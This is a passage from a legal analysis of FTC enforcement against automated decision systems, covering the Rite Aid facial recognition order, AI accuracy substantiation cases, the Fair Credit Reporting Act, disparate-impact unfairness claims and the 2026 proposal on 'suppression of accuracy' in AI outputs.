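| Missing precaution | Its main inventory covered about 15,000 of roughly 450,000 devices | It never tested how often alerts were wrong |
| Breach of its own policy | It sometimes kept activity logs for seven days instead of a year | Staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts |
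| Known problem left in place | It failed to remove a file after an attack, and an intruder used it later | It kept pictures that had set off hundreds of doubtful alerts |
| Injury | Stolen log-in details, and visitors sent to pornography | Searches, public accusations, lost purchases and calls to the police |
| Why people could not avoid it | Customers could not inspect its security | Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system |
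| Costs and benefits | Two sentences | One sentence |

In 2010 Rite Aid settled a data security case in which the FTC accused it of deception for claiming to protect personal information reasonably when it did not. In 2023 the FTC did not need to allege deception, because it alleged that the careless use of facial recognition was unfair in itself. The new complaint also accused Rite Aid of violating the 2010 order by failing to check whether companies that received its customers' data could protect it.

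Causation was easier to show in the Rite Aid case than in a data security case. After a breach, the company can usually blame a criminal, but Rite Aid's own employees searched people and ordered them out. The injury was more open to dispute, because much of it was humiliation, and under the 1980 policy statement distress ordinarily does not count. The FTC also alleged that people had been prevented from buying things, had suffered damage to their reputations and had risked wrongful arrest. Those injuries look substantial, but a company that fought such a case could make the agency prove how many people had suffered them.

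In its facial recognition case against Rite Aid, the FTC also avoided the hardest question about automated decisions, which is how many mistakes are acceptable. Using better photographs and removing those that kept matching the wrong people would have reduced false alerts without helping any thief escape. The FTC did not allege that Rite Aid had set the threshold for an alert too low. To argue that, it would have had to say how many innocent customers a shop may stop for each thief it catches.

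### Why most alerts can be false

A system that is right about nearly everyone can still produce mostly false alerts if the people it looks for are rare. Suppose a chain of shops scans 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to people on its list. If the software detects 90% of the listed people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

- True alerts: 90% of 100 = 90
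- False alerts: 0.1% of 999,900 = about 1,000
- Share of alerts that are correct: 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) = about 8%

The vendor could truthfully say that the software classified 99.9% of faces correctly, yet about eleven out of twelve alerts would be wrong.

Something similar seems to have happened in 2024, when New York tested Evolv's weapon scanners in its subway. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and that the trial found twelve knives and no guns. If every knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct.

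The invented example helps explain what "likely to cause substantial injury" means. An innocent customer has a one in a thousand chance of setting off a false alert on any visit, which people wouldn't ordinarily call likely. But an employee who treats the subject of an alert as a thief will probably be wrong, and some false accusations are practically certain across the whole chain. If employees confront the customer after one false alert in five, they will wrongly confront about 200 people.

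The FTC has good reason to consider harm across a whole chain of stores, because the statute refers to injury to "consumers" and the agency has long added up harms to many people. This makes injury easier to show in a case like Rite Aid's than in LabMD's, where the commissioners had to argue that one exposed file was likely to injure somebody. A company that has scanned a million faces has probably injured people already, so the FTC can rely on past harm instead of predicting it.

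The same figures can be used to value a precaution. If better photographs cut the false match rate to 0.01%, the chain would have about 100 false alerts instead of 1,000, and would still detect 90 listed people. Raising the threshold might achieve the same reduction, but if it also lowered detection from 90% to 70%, the chain would miss 20 more listed people. Most people would probably accept that trade-off if the 20 were shoplifters, but perhaps not if they were carrying guns into a school.

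A longer list makes the problem worse. The software compares each customer with every picture in the database, so if each picture is about equally likely to cause a false match, doubling the list roughly doubles the number of false alerts. True alerts increase only if the newly added people come back. Rite Aid added as many people as possible and generally kept their pictures indefinitely, which probably made its alerts less reliable.

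### What Rite Aid had to do

The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or on its websites for five years. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, a remedy the FTC had already used against Everalbum.

The order also set conditions for using facial recognition after the ban, and for using any other automated system that analyses people's bodies, voices or movements for security. Rite Aid would have to test such a system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, under conditions close to those in its shops. The tests would have to cover the employees' role as well as the software. Rite Aid would also have to establish how often the results were wrong, partly by checking them against other evidence such as an identity document, and whether the error rate varied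 by race, sex, age or disability.

Other duties addressed particular failures in the complaint. Rite Aid would have to review its database every month, remove any picture involved in two or more wrong results, and train employees to judge matches and be aware of people's tendency to trust a machine. With some exceptions for safety, it would have to notify people when it added them to the database or took harmful action against them because of a match. Anyone who complained would be entitled to an acknowledgement within seven days and an answer within another thirty.

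A judge could check most of these duties, as the Eleventh Circuit had required in LabMD's case. One of the most important, that Rite Aid not use a system without scientific evidence that its outputs were "likely to be accurate", is less clear. The order's definition of an output includes both alerts and "determinations". In the invented example, 99.9% of the software's decisions are correct but 92% of its alerts are wrong, so Rite Aid could have argued that such software passed and the FTC that it failed. The FTC could also have relied on another part of the order, which required Rite Aid to stop using a system if the company had reason to believe that errors might seriously harm customers and had not fixed the problem.

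Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who approved the settlement, wanted other companies to treat the order as "a baseline" for their own programmes (Bloomberg Law, *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice*, 2023). The order does not bind those companies. There will also be little evidence of how well the programme works in practice, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, long before the ban would have ended.

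### Claims about accuracy

Most of the FTC's cases about automated decision systems are about advertising and rely on a rule called substantiation. A seller who makes a factual claim about a product implies that he has a reasonable basis for it. If he has none when he makes the claim, the claim is deceptive, even if it later proves true. How much evidence he needs depends on the kind of claim, the harm it would do if it were false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect.

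According to the FTC, DoNotPay, an online subscription service, had no evidence to support its advertisements for "the world's first robot lawyer". It never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and it did not hire lawyers to check the chatbot's work. An order that the commissioners approved in January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the settlement.

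Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3% accurate, but it relied on evidence about the wrong kind of text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on the abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic writing, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose. The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text. The model correctly classified at best 74.5% of a mixture of human and AI-written texts, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written ones.

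The FTC compared this performance to a coin toss. That is fair for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to see whether the tool detects it, but less fair as a description of the tool as a whole. If half of the texts in the mixture were human and both figures came from the same test, the model would have correctly cleared about 96% of the human writing. A student accused of cheating would care most about the 4% wrongly flagged as AI-written, but the complaint does not give an error rate for human writing. As with Rite Aid's alerts, a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake that harm different people.

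Part of the problem with Evolv, the maker of the weapon scanners in the New York trial, was that it had influenced its own evidence. Evolv said its scanners used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects, and it sold them to more than 800 schools. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC. The scanners apparently could not both catch knives and avoid false alarms as well as Evolv had advertised.

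Evolv told customers that a "fully independent third party" had tested the scanners. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) recounts the allegation that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove unfavourable results from the report. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version but withheld a longer one, in which the scanners detected only 58% of knives and missed two very small handguns. The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' performance and let some schools cancel their contracts.

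IntelliVision advertised that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the company had used pictures of only about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested the software and found that its error rates differed by sex and region of birth. Ferguson voted for the settlement, but in the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) he denied that bias must mean unequal error rates. He reasoned that because IntelliVision had not said what it meant by "bias", it needed evidence for every meaning that a reasonable customer might have understood.

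The FTC has continued to bring such cases. In August 2026 it finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which had allegedly lied to their customers about an AI-powered "active listening" service for targeting adverts. The three had to pay a total of $930,000 (FTC, 2026).

### How substantiation works as a duty to test

Anyone who advertises an accuracy figure must therefore test the system first. A company that calls its tenant-screening software "95% accurate" needs test results for tenants like those its customers will screen. A test on credit card applicants is not enough, for the same reason that Workado could not rely on academic abstracts. If landlords might reasonably think the figure means that 95% of the people the software rejects would have been bad tenants, the company needs evidence for that too, or it must explain what the figure means.

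The orders make this duty more explicit. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says Workado must keep the evidence for its claims and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. Customers and competitors can then look for weaknesses, which may be more useful than waiting for the FTC to do so. What counts as enough evidence is still unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says companies will probably need information about how a model was tested and trained.

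But a company can avoid the duty by making no claims. Rite Aid's first vendor stated in its contract, in capital letters, that it made no promises about accuracy. The FTC charged neither of Rite Aid's vendors in that case, but it did charge IntelliVision, which had boasted about similar technology. The FTC might argue that selling software for identifying thieves implies that it is reasonably fit for that purpose. A plain disclaimer greatly weakens this argument, at least when the buyer is a large company able to review the contract.

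Even when substantiation applies, it mainly protects the buyer. Evolv's settlement let some schools cancel their contracts but gave nothing to pupils whom the scanners had wrongly stopped. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv stressed that the FTC had challenged its past marketing and not the "core efficacy" of its products. The account is self-interested but broadly correct about the order, which would let Evolv keep selling a scanner that misses many knives if it described the scanner honestly. A landlord could likewise buy software that its maker openly describes as unreliable and use it to reject applicants who never saw the description.

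### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

Congress had dealt with part of this problem in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act covers companies that collect or evaluate information about people and supply it to others for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing. These companies, which include sellers of tenant-screening reports, must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about each person. The duty applies regardless of what the company has promised, and the FTC does not have to prove a substantial injury or weigh it against benefits.

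The notice that a landlord must give a rejected applicant also has to explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute mistakes. A landlord who accepts an applicant but asks for a larger deposit because of a report must give the same notice. If an applicant disputes something, the company that supplied the report normally has thirty days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or it cannot verify. Rite Aid's order includes a similar complaints procedure, so the FTC had to negotiate with one company for something Congress had already required of a whole industry.

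In 2018 the FTC used the Act against RealPage, the company that had attached someone else's arrest record to Davone Jackson. The agency alleged that, for more than five years, RealPage's software had matched rental applicants with criminal records too loosely, requiring the same last name but only an approximate match on a first name, a middle name or a date of birth. It also alleged that RealPage had no procedures to check that the results were accurate. RealPage settled for a civil penalty of $3 million. The Act allows civil penalties for a knowing pattern of violations, so the FTC could seek one without an earlier order against RealPage.

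AppFolio, which makes software for property managers, paid $4.25 million in 2020 to settle similar charges. It had bought criminal and eviction records from another company and, according to the FTC, had not taken reasonable steps to make sure they were accurate before putting them in its reports. AppFolio had a duty to take those steps even though it had bought the data.

People can also sue under the Act themselves. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold businesses a service that warned them if a customer might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his name resembled two on the list, and he sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy.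 In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 could recover damages over the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to a business. The others had not shown a concrete injury, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

The verdict supports the argument that failing to compare dates of birth can be unreasonable, which is close to what went wrong for Jackson. But the jury applied a statute that expressly requires accuracy, which Section 5 does not.

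The Act leaves large gaps. It generally does not apply to a company that uses only its own experience with a person, so it probably would not have covered Rite Aid's list of suspected shoplifters. A landlord who runs his own scoring software on application forms may also fall outside it. The Act also deals much better with false facts than with bad predictions. If a screening company correctly reports that an applicant was late with two payments, and its software gives this far too much weight, the report contains no error for the applicant to correct.

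### Settlements and the present Commission

All the FTC cases in this section ended in settlements. A federal court entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Evolv, but the parties had agreed on its terms and the judge did not decide whether Evolv had deceived anyone. DoNotPay, like Rite Aid, neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The advertising cases have strong legal support because courts have upheld the substantiation rule many times in cases about ordinary products, but no court has tested the FTC's theory that the careless use of an automated decision system is unfair.

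Under Ferguson, the FTC still uses substantiation. The commissioners approved the final order against Workado 3-0 in August 2025, and the Cox settlement followed a year later. They also want to apply deception law more broadly. In July 2026 they proposed a policy statement warning companies that they may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" an AI model's outputs to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

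The FTC has also continued to allege unfairness in recent cases about data and security. In August 2026, it joined 22 states in suing Amazon over allegedly deceptive and unfair practices that raised prices in its advertising auctions, according to Newsroom America. But it does not appear to have brought another case like Rite Aid's, in which the unfair practice was relying on an untested system to judge people. Ferguson did not vote on that settlement because he was not yet a commissioner.

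## Biased decisions: what the unfairness test reaches and how deception can cut the other way

Rite Aid's system harmed people by misidentifying them, so the FTC could object to it without deciding how results for different groups should compare. That question does arise with other systems. Suppose a lender's software predicts defaults fairly well and is not given applicants' race, but approves 80% of White applicants and 68% of Black applicants. This may be disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, but it is not disparate treatment, in which a decision depends on race or another protected characteristic.

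*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three stages of a disparate impact case in lending. (UDAP stands for unfair or deceptive acts or practices.) The plaintiff first shows that a practice produces a gap between groups. The lender can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

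Congress wrote its discrimination laws for particular settings, such as housing, credit and employment, while Section 5 covers most of the economy. If discrimination is "unfair", the FTC can act where no civil rights statute applies.

### How discrimination became an unfairness claim

Dennis Hirsch discussed the idea in a 2014 article on big data and the FTC's unfairness authority. In 2023 Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas published *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, on how the FTC could overcome the limitations of discrimination law. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra argued in 2020 that direct evidence of racist intent is hard to find, and he thought Section 5 could be "an important gap-filler to combat discrimination across the economy".

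The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, which the agency issued in August 2026 to renounce the theory, recounts how the commissioners split over it. In March 2022 the four commissioners deadlocked over adding such a claim to a settlement with Napleton, a car dealer. By October there were five commissioners, and three of them approved an unfairness charge against another dealer, Passport Automotive Group, for allegedly charging Black and Latino customers more. The case concerned a dealer's prices, not software, but the theory did not depend on who or what had set the price. Passport settled, and the FTC made similar claims in three more complaints by August 2024, always on party-line votes.

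The majority in Passport applied the ordinary three-part unfairness test. Injury was easy to show because customers who paid more had lost money. It is less clear how large a gap between groups has to be. Gillis and colleagues report that some commentators would take a gap in loan approvals seriously under disparate impact law once one group's approval rate falls below 90% of the other's. The lender in the example would fail that test, because 68 is 85% of 80. Nobody has set an equivalent figure for Section 5. "Substantial injury" might require a bigger gap than discrimination law does, or a smaller gap might be enough if it hurt a few people badly.

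The gap is better understood as evidence that the extra charge had nothing to do with the dealer's costs than as the injury itself. A dealer who overcharged every customer by $500 would create no gap, yet would do more harm than one who overcharged only some of them.

The theory is strongest on avoidability. People cannot change their race to get a better price, and they rarely know what other customers paid. Until 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, said in its examination manual that "consumers cannot reasonably avoid discrimination". A rejected borrower can try another lender, but Gillis and colleagues point out that lenders' algorithms are opaque and increasingly alike. Even when it renounced the theory, the FTC thought customers would probably not know about a disparity.

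Selbst and Barocas noted that the assessment of benefits depends on how the practice is defined. If the practice is automated lending in general, quicker and cheaper loans will outweigh almost any gap. If it is the use of one model when a fairer one was available, only the chosen model's advantages over the fairer one count as benefits. If it is the gap itself, it is hard to think of any benefit to consumers. According to the FTC, the Passport majority took this last approach and so made the claim nearly impossible to defend against. Comparing two models seems the most reasonable approach, and it resembles how the FTC weighs a missing precaution in data security cases.

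### The case against

Commissioner Noah Phillips dissented from the discrimination claim in Passport, and the FTC's 2026 statement adopts much of his reasoning. The reasoning is that when Congress bans discrimination, it uses the word and carefully specifies the setting and the protected groups. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, forbids employers to discriminate by religion, but Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, does not mention religion. Section 5 does not list protected groups, or specify whether intent matters or when a company may justify different outcomes between groups.

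Chopra's "gap-filler" theory also has a timing problem. Congress banned unfair practices in 1938, decades before it passed the civil rights laws whose gaps Section 5 was supposed to fill. Andrew Ferguson, dissenting from a similar claim in 2024, said the theory assumed that Congress had passed the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history "but that we failed to notice".

Section 5 does not mention biased decisions, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that the law excludes them, because its drafters deliberately kept it general. It does not mention data security either, yet the Third Circuit let the FTC use it against Wyndham despite later, narrower laws on the subject.

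Phillips's point about missing defences is better. A company accused under the Fair Housing Act can show that its rule serves a real need and that no fairer rule would serve it as well. Under Section 5, it might still lose if a judge thought the harm exceeded the benefit. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about agency power since *Wyndham*. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required "clear congressional authorization" when an agency claims an extraordinary power under an old statute. A power to examine racial disparities across the economy fits that description much better than the power at issue in *Wyndham*, which was to sue a hotel company for lacking a firewall.

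The only court to consider a similar theory rejected it. In March 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said it would treat discrimination as unfair, even where the fair lending laws might not apply. It relied on an unfairness clause that Congress had modelled on the FTC's. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in 2023 a federal district judge in Texas struck down the policy. He reasoned that Congress had given the bureau power over discrimination in specific areas, and would have been much clearer if it had meant to grant a general power. The bureau dropped its appeal in 2025, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

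The Texas ruling is useful evidence of how a judge might treat a claim like Passport's, but it is one trial judge's view of a different statute. The FTC gives it a good deal of weight, although it binds only the parties. In the same document, the FTC cites that limit to discount several district court rulings that allowed disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The agency's conduct suggests that it doubted the theory. In August 2024 it charged the dealer Coulter with unfair discrimination in a case that had already settled. The next day it sued Asbury, a dealer that had refused to settle, and left the claim out, although Ferguson called the facts substantively identical. He inferred that the majority did not want a court to examine the claim. Phillips had noted that the unfair discrimination claim against Passport added nothing, because the more conventional charges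 covered the same conduct and allowed the same remedies. So these cases do not show what the theory would achieve where Section 5 was the only law available.

### What the FTC gave up in August 2026

On 7 August 2026 the FTC's two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to stop bringing disparate impact claims under any law and any discrimination claims under Section 5. They were carrying out an April 2025 executive order and acting on their own reading of the statutes. The FTC also agreed to relax some of the obligations it had imposed on Napleton, Passport and a person formerly associated with Coulter.

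The statement also makes a policy argument that does not depend on the wording of Section 5. Nearly every business rule affects some groups more than others, so a company that fears liability can protect itself only by balancing its results by race. The commissioners think a law that pushes companies to do this is probably unconstitutional. They also distrust the statistics. When a company has no data on race, investigators often infer it from surnames and addresses, and critics say this method misclassifies many members of racial minorities.

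The first part of this argument is too broad. Disparate impact law has never condemned every gap, because the business justification defence excuses most of them. But that part is a fair criticism of the Passport theory, which had no equivalent defence.

The FTC will still bring cases of intentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its statement does not bind later commissioners or change other laws. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that disparate impact remains in Title VII and other statutes, which no agency can repeal. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that it applies under the Fair Housing Act, so rejected tenants can still try to use it against a screening company. A complaint like the one against Rite Aid would also mostly survive, because it rested on the company's failure to test for errors, not on differences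 between groups.

### How the two tests treat the same model

If a later Commission revived the theory, it would need to know whether unfairness and disparate impact lead to different results. Gillis and colleagues tried to find out by applying both to the same lending software. They used three public datasets:

- **Adult Income**, from the 1994 US census, where the task was to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000. The groups were White and non-White people.
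- **German Credit**, where the task was to sort applicants into good and bad risks. The groups were men and women.
- **Mortgage applications** from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. The task was to predict whether the lender had approved the loan, and the groups were again White and non-White applicants.

For each dataset they trained many models of five common types, some with tools designed to reduce disparities. They kept the more accurate ones, which left between 250 and 464 models per dataset. They then plotted each model's accuracy (the share of its predictions that were correct) against the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The baseline was the model the imaginary lender was using, and they asked which of the others the law might require the lender to adopt instead.

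For disparate impact, an alternative qualified if it was less discriminatory than the baseline and not much less accurate. The researchers considered several limits on the loss of accuracy, the most lenient being 2%. Lenders had told earlier researchers that they often use a margin of one or two percentage points.

For unfairness, the researchers turned the weighing of injury against benefit into an exchange rate. Let *a* be the points of accuracy lost and *g* the points by which the gap shrinks. An alternative qualifies if

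*a* ≤ *c* × *g*

The strictest setting, *c* = 0.25, requires the gap to shrink by four points for every point of accuracy lost, while the most lenient, *c* = 1, requires only one.

In the mortgage data, the researchers singled out three alternatives. Model A was more accurate and fairer than the baseline. Model B qualified under disparate impact but at none of the unfairness settings. Model C qualified at two of the unfairness settings but not under disparate impact. The table uses invented figures to show how the two tests can give different results.

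| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approvals | Disparate impact (2-point limit) | Unfairness, one for one | Unfairness, two for one | Unfairness, four for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 12 points | – | – | – | – |
| A | 90.5% | 8 points | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| B | 89% | 11.5 points | Qualifies | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| C | 86% | 2 points | Fails | Qualifies | Qualifies | Fails |

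Model B loses little accuracy but hardly reduces the gap, so even that small loss isn't worthwhile. Model C loses four points of accuracy, or 400 more wrong predictions in every 10,000 applications, and nearly closes the gap. Disparate impact law would let the lender refuse Model C, but an unfairness test might not. The real data contained similar trade-offs. In the German data, some models nearly eliminated the gap between men and women with a 4.5% loss of accuracy.

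This gives some support to Phillips and the present commissioners, who feared that Section 5 could prohibit a practice even if no alternative served the company equally well. It also shows that a lender could pass the unfairness test and still be liable under discrimination law, so the test would not simply be a stricter version of that law.

The results depend heavily on the researchers' choices, which they describe as one reasonable interpretation among several. They counted only accuracy as a benefit and left out lower prices and wider access to credit, which the FTC would ordinarily consider. No court or agency has endorsed an exchange rate between accuracy and equality, let alone one that stays the same however large the gap. The simulation also leaves out avoidability and the business justification, so it does not test either doctrine as a whole. The researchers picked the mortgage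 baseline knowing that better models existed. They argue that this is realistic because a lender who looks only for accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest model by chance.

Another problem with the mortgage data is that the models were predicting whether lenders had approved people, not whether borrowers had repaid. A model could therefore score well by copying lenders' past decisions, including any discriminatory ones. What an accuracy score measures is also central to a policy the FTC proposed in the summer of 2026.

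### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026, five weeks before it renounced discrimination claims, the FTC proposed to treat some attempts to reduce bias as deception. The commissioners voted 2-0 to seek public comment on the proposal, titled *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which starts from the premise that AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask, faithfully and accurately. Consumers therefore reasonably expect truthful answers, within the limits of the technology. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may be misleading them. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions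 to correct "historical injustices".

Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception. AI models sometimes invent facts, which engineers call hallucination, and the FTC accepts that this results from the limits of the technology. A company would be at risk only if it misrepresented how often its model does this. A company can also lawfully steer its system if it tells people it is doing so. But the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, so a sentence in the terms of service will probably not be enough.

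The proposal is aimed at state legislatures as well as companies. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. According to the FTC, the original Act required AI companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, even when the impact came from a customer's foreseeable use of the product. Colorado has since revised the Act, but the FTC still objects because the new version may make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

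A developer with that kind of liability might adjust its model to narrow the gaps between groups. The FTC says that doing so without adequate disclosure may deceive users, and that obeying a state law is no excuse. It also says that Section 5 overrides state law where the two conflict. Comments closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

### The defence of the proposal

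The theory is most convincing for software that makes a specific, testable prediction. Suppose a developer advertises a tenant score as the best available forecast of unpaid rent. To avoid liability in Colorado, it quietly raises the scores of applicants from groups with lower averages, which makes the forecasts less accurate. The landlord would probably want to know that he isn't getting the forecast he paid for. This is close to the Sitejabber case, in which a rating did not measure what readers thought it did. A developer who disclosed the adjustment would avoid the problem.

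Hidden steering in chatbots is also a reasonable worry. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, notes that people now rely on AI for financial and legal guidance and for medical decisions. An owner who secretly trained a chatbot to favour his own politics in answers to factual questions would abuse that reliance, whichever side he was on. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer free speech objections by saying that it is acting only against misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

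### Objections from left and right

Critics with very different politics asked the FTC to withdraw or narrow the proposal. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complained that the agency had not identified "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". A policy statement, unlike a lawsuit, does not need a victim. But the theory rests on what consumers believe, and the FTC would have to prove that belief in court if no company had expressly made the promise. Chatbot warnings are only a partial answer to the theory, because a notice such as OpenAI's "ChatGPT can make mistakes" prepares users for errors but not for deliberate steering.

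Three digital rights groups challenge the idea of accuracy itself in a joint comment (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). They accept that the word has a clear meaning for software that diagnoses disease, because doctors can check the answer, but find it less clear for software that ranks job applicants. They consider it incoherent for a general chatbot, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's algorithm is "accurate" as a whole.

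They explain that a language model first learns statistical patterns from a huge collection of text, and "accuracy" at that stage only means reproducing those patterns well. The resulting model is not much use, so developers train it further to answer questions and behave sensibly, often by having people choose between possible answers. Every stage involves human judgment, so there is no neutral original version for a company to depart from.

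This is a strong objection to any general duty of accuracy, but it does not rule out deceptive steering. Someone who asks a chatbot when a war ended wants the right date, and a developer who trained it to give a wrong one could not defend itself by pointing out that all training involves choices. The objection is much stronger when the question is whether the war was justified.

The FTC's premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate is also doubtful. The National Consumer Law Center says in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that this premise contradicts more than a decade of research. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, also calls for the proposed policy to be withdrawn. Beaudet makes a similar complaint for the Digital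 Chamber, a trade association, explaining that facial recognition needs fine-tuning to work equally well on Black and White faces. This fine-tuning removes errors, and the FTC itself required Rite Aid to test for such differences in accuracy.

The simulation of lending models partly supports the critics. Some of the most accurate models that Gillis and colleagues found came from tools for reducing disparities. But other models were less accurate because they narrowed the gap, as model C is in the table. The proposal would be easier to defend if the FTC limited it to undisclosed trade-offs of that kind and stated that correcting errors is not deception.

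Most of the critics object on free speech grounds. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to display as protected expression. They ask what people would think if an agency told newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. They also argue that the FTC has taken sides. Its examples of distortion are the correction of "historical injustices" and the pursuit of "so-called 'equity'", and a related order on federal purchasing lists ideas the administration rejects, including systemic racism. A later Commission could use the same reasoning against a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate change.

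The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, largely agrees, although it shares the FTC's concern about state laws. In its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), it counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills nationwide, most of them in the states, and says it wants Congress to set a national framework. But it says Section 5 is not "a blank check for algorithmic speech-policing". The Washington Legal Foundation also urged withdrawal in *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), because of the First Amendment and the risk to innovation.

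The newspaper comparison works well for a chatbot's account of history or politics, but less well for a tenant score, which a landlord buys for one purpose and which contributes nothing to public debate. The FTC can also act when a company makes a specific false claim about its own software, as it did against Workado. A developer that advertised "no political adjustments" but made them would have little constitutional protection. The proposal goes further and infers a promise from how companies generally sell AI, which creates the greatest constitutional risk.

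The argument for overriding Colorado's law is weaker if disclosure cures the deception, because a developer can then obey both Colorado and the FTC by adjusting its model and disclosing the adjustment. The two laws would conflict only if Colorado required secrecy, and nothing in the FTC's account suggests that it does. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency might argue instead that state liability encourages adjustments that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is more plausible, but a court would probably want evidence that adequate disclosure was impractical.

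### Opposite policies under one clause

In August the commissioners wrote that courts distrust an agency that finds a sweeping new power in an old statute. Critics could make the same objection to the proposal the commissioners had published in July. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since deception is a better established basis than unfair discrimination. But the Passport majority and the present commissioners both used general wording from 1938 to push companies in opposite directions on how they deal with racial disparities.

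In late 2022, the lender choosing among the models in the table had reason to consider model C, because the FTC might have called the 12-point gap unfair. By the summer of 2026, it had reason to avoid adopting model C quietly, because the FTC might call the lost accuracy deceptive if the lender or its supplier had promised the best prediction. Congress had not amended Section 5 in between. A lender making a ten-year investment in software cannot rely on either reading, though model A would be reasonably safe because it is both fairer and more accurate.

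## AI developers and agents: who answers for what the system does

The lender in that example probably bought its software from another company, which may have built it on a third company's general AI model. Suppose a developer trains a model that can summarise any document. A screening company uses it to read court records, and a landlord turns away a tenant because the model confused two people with the same name. The tenant has dealt only with the landlord, and the developer has never heard of either.

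If only the landlord is liable, the companies best able to correct the mistake have little reason to do so. If the developer is liable for everything its customers do, it has to foresee every use of a general tool and may decide not to sell it. The FTC could divide responsibility fairly easily in its endorsement cases because the parties had usually agreed on a particular message, but the developer of a general model and the landlord have no such agreement.

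### Means and instrumentalities

The FTC's main doctrine for suppliers, means and instrumentalities, makes a firm liable for supplying others with the tools of deception, as Devumi did when it sold fake Twitter followers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case. Winsted Hosiery had sold shops clothing falsely labelled as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops knew the labels were false. The Court still held Winsted responsible, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

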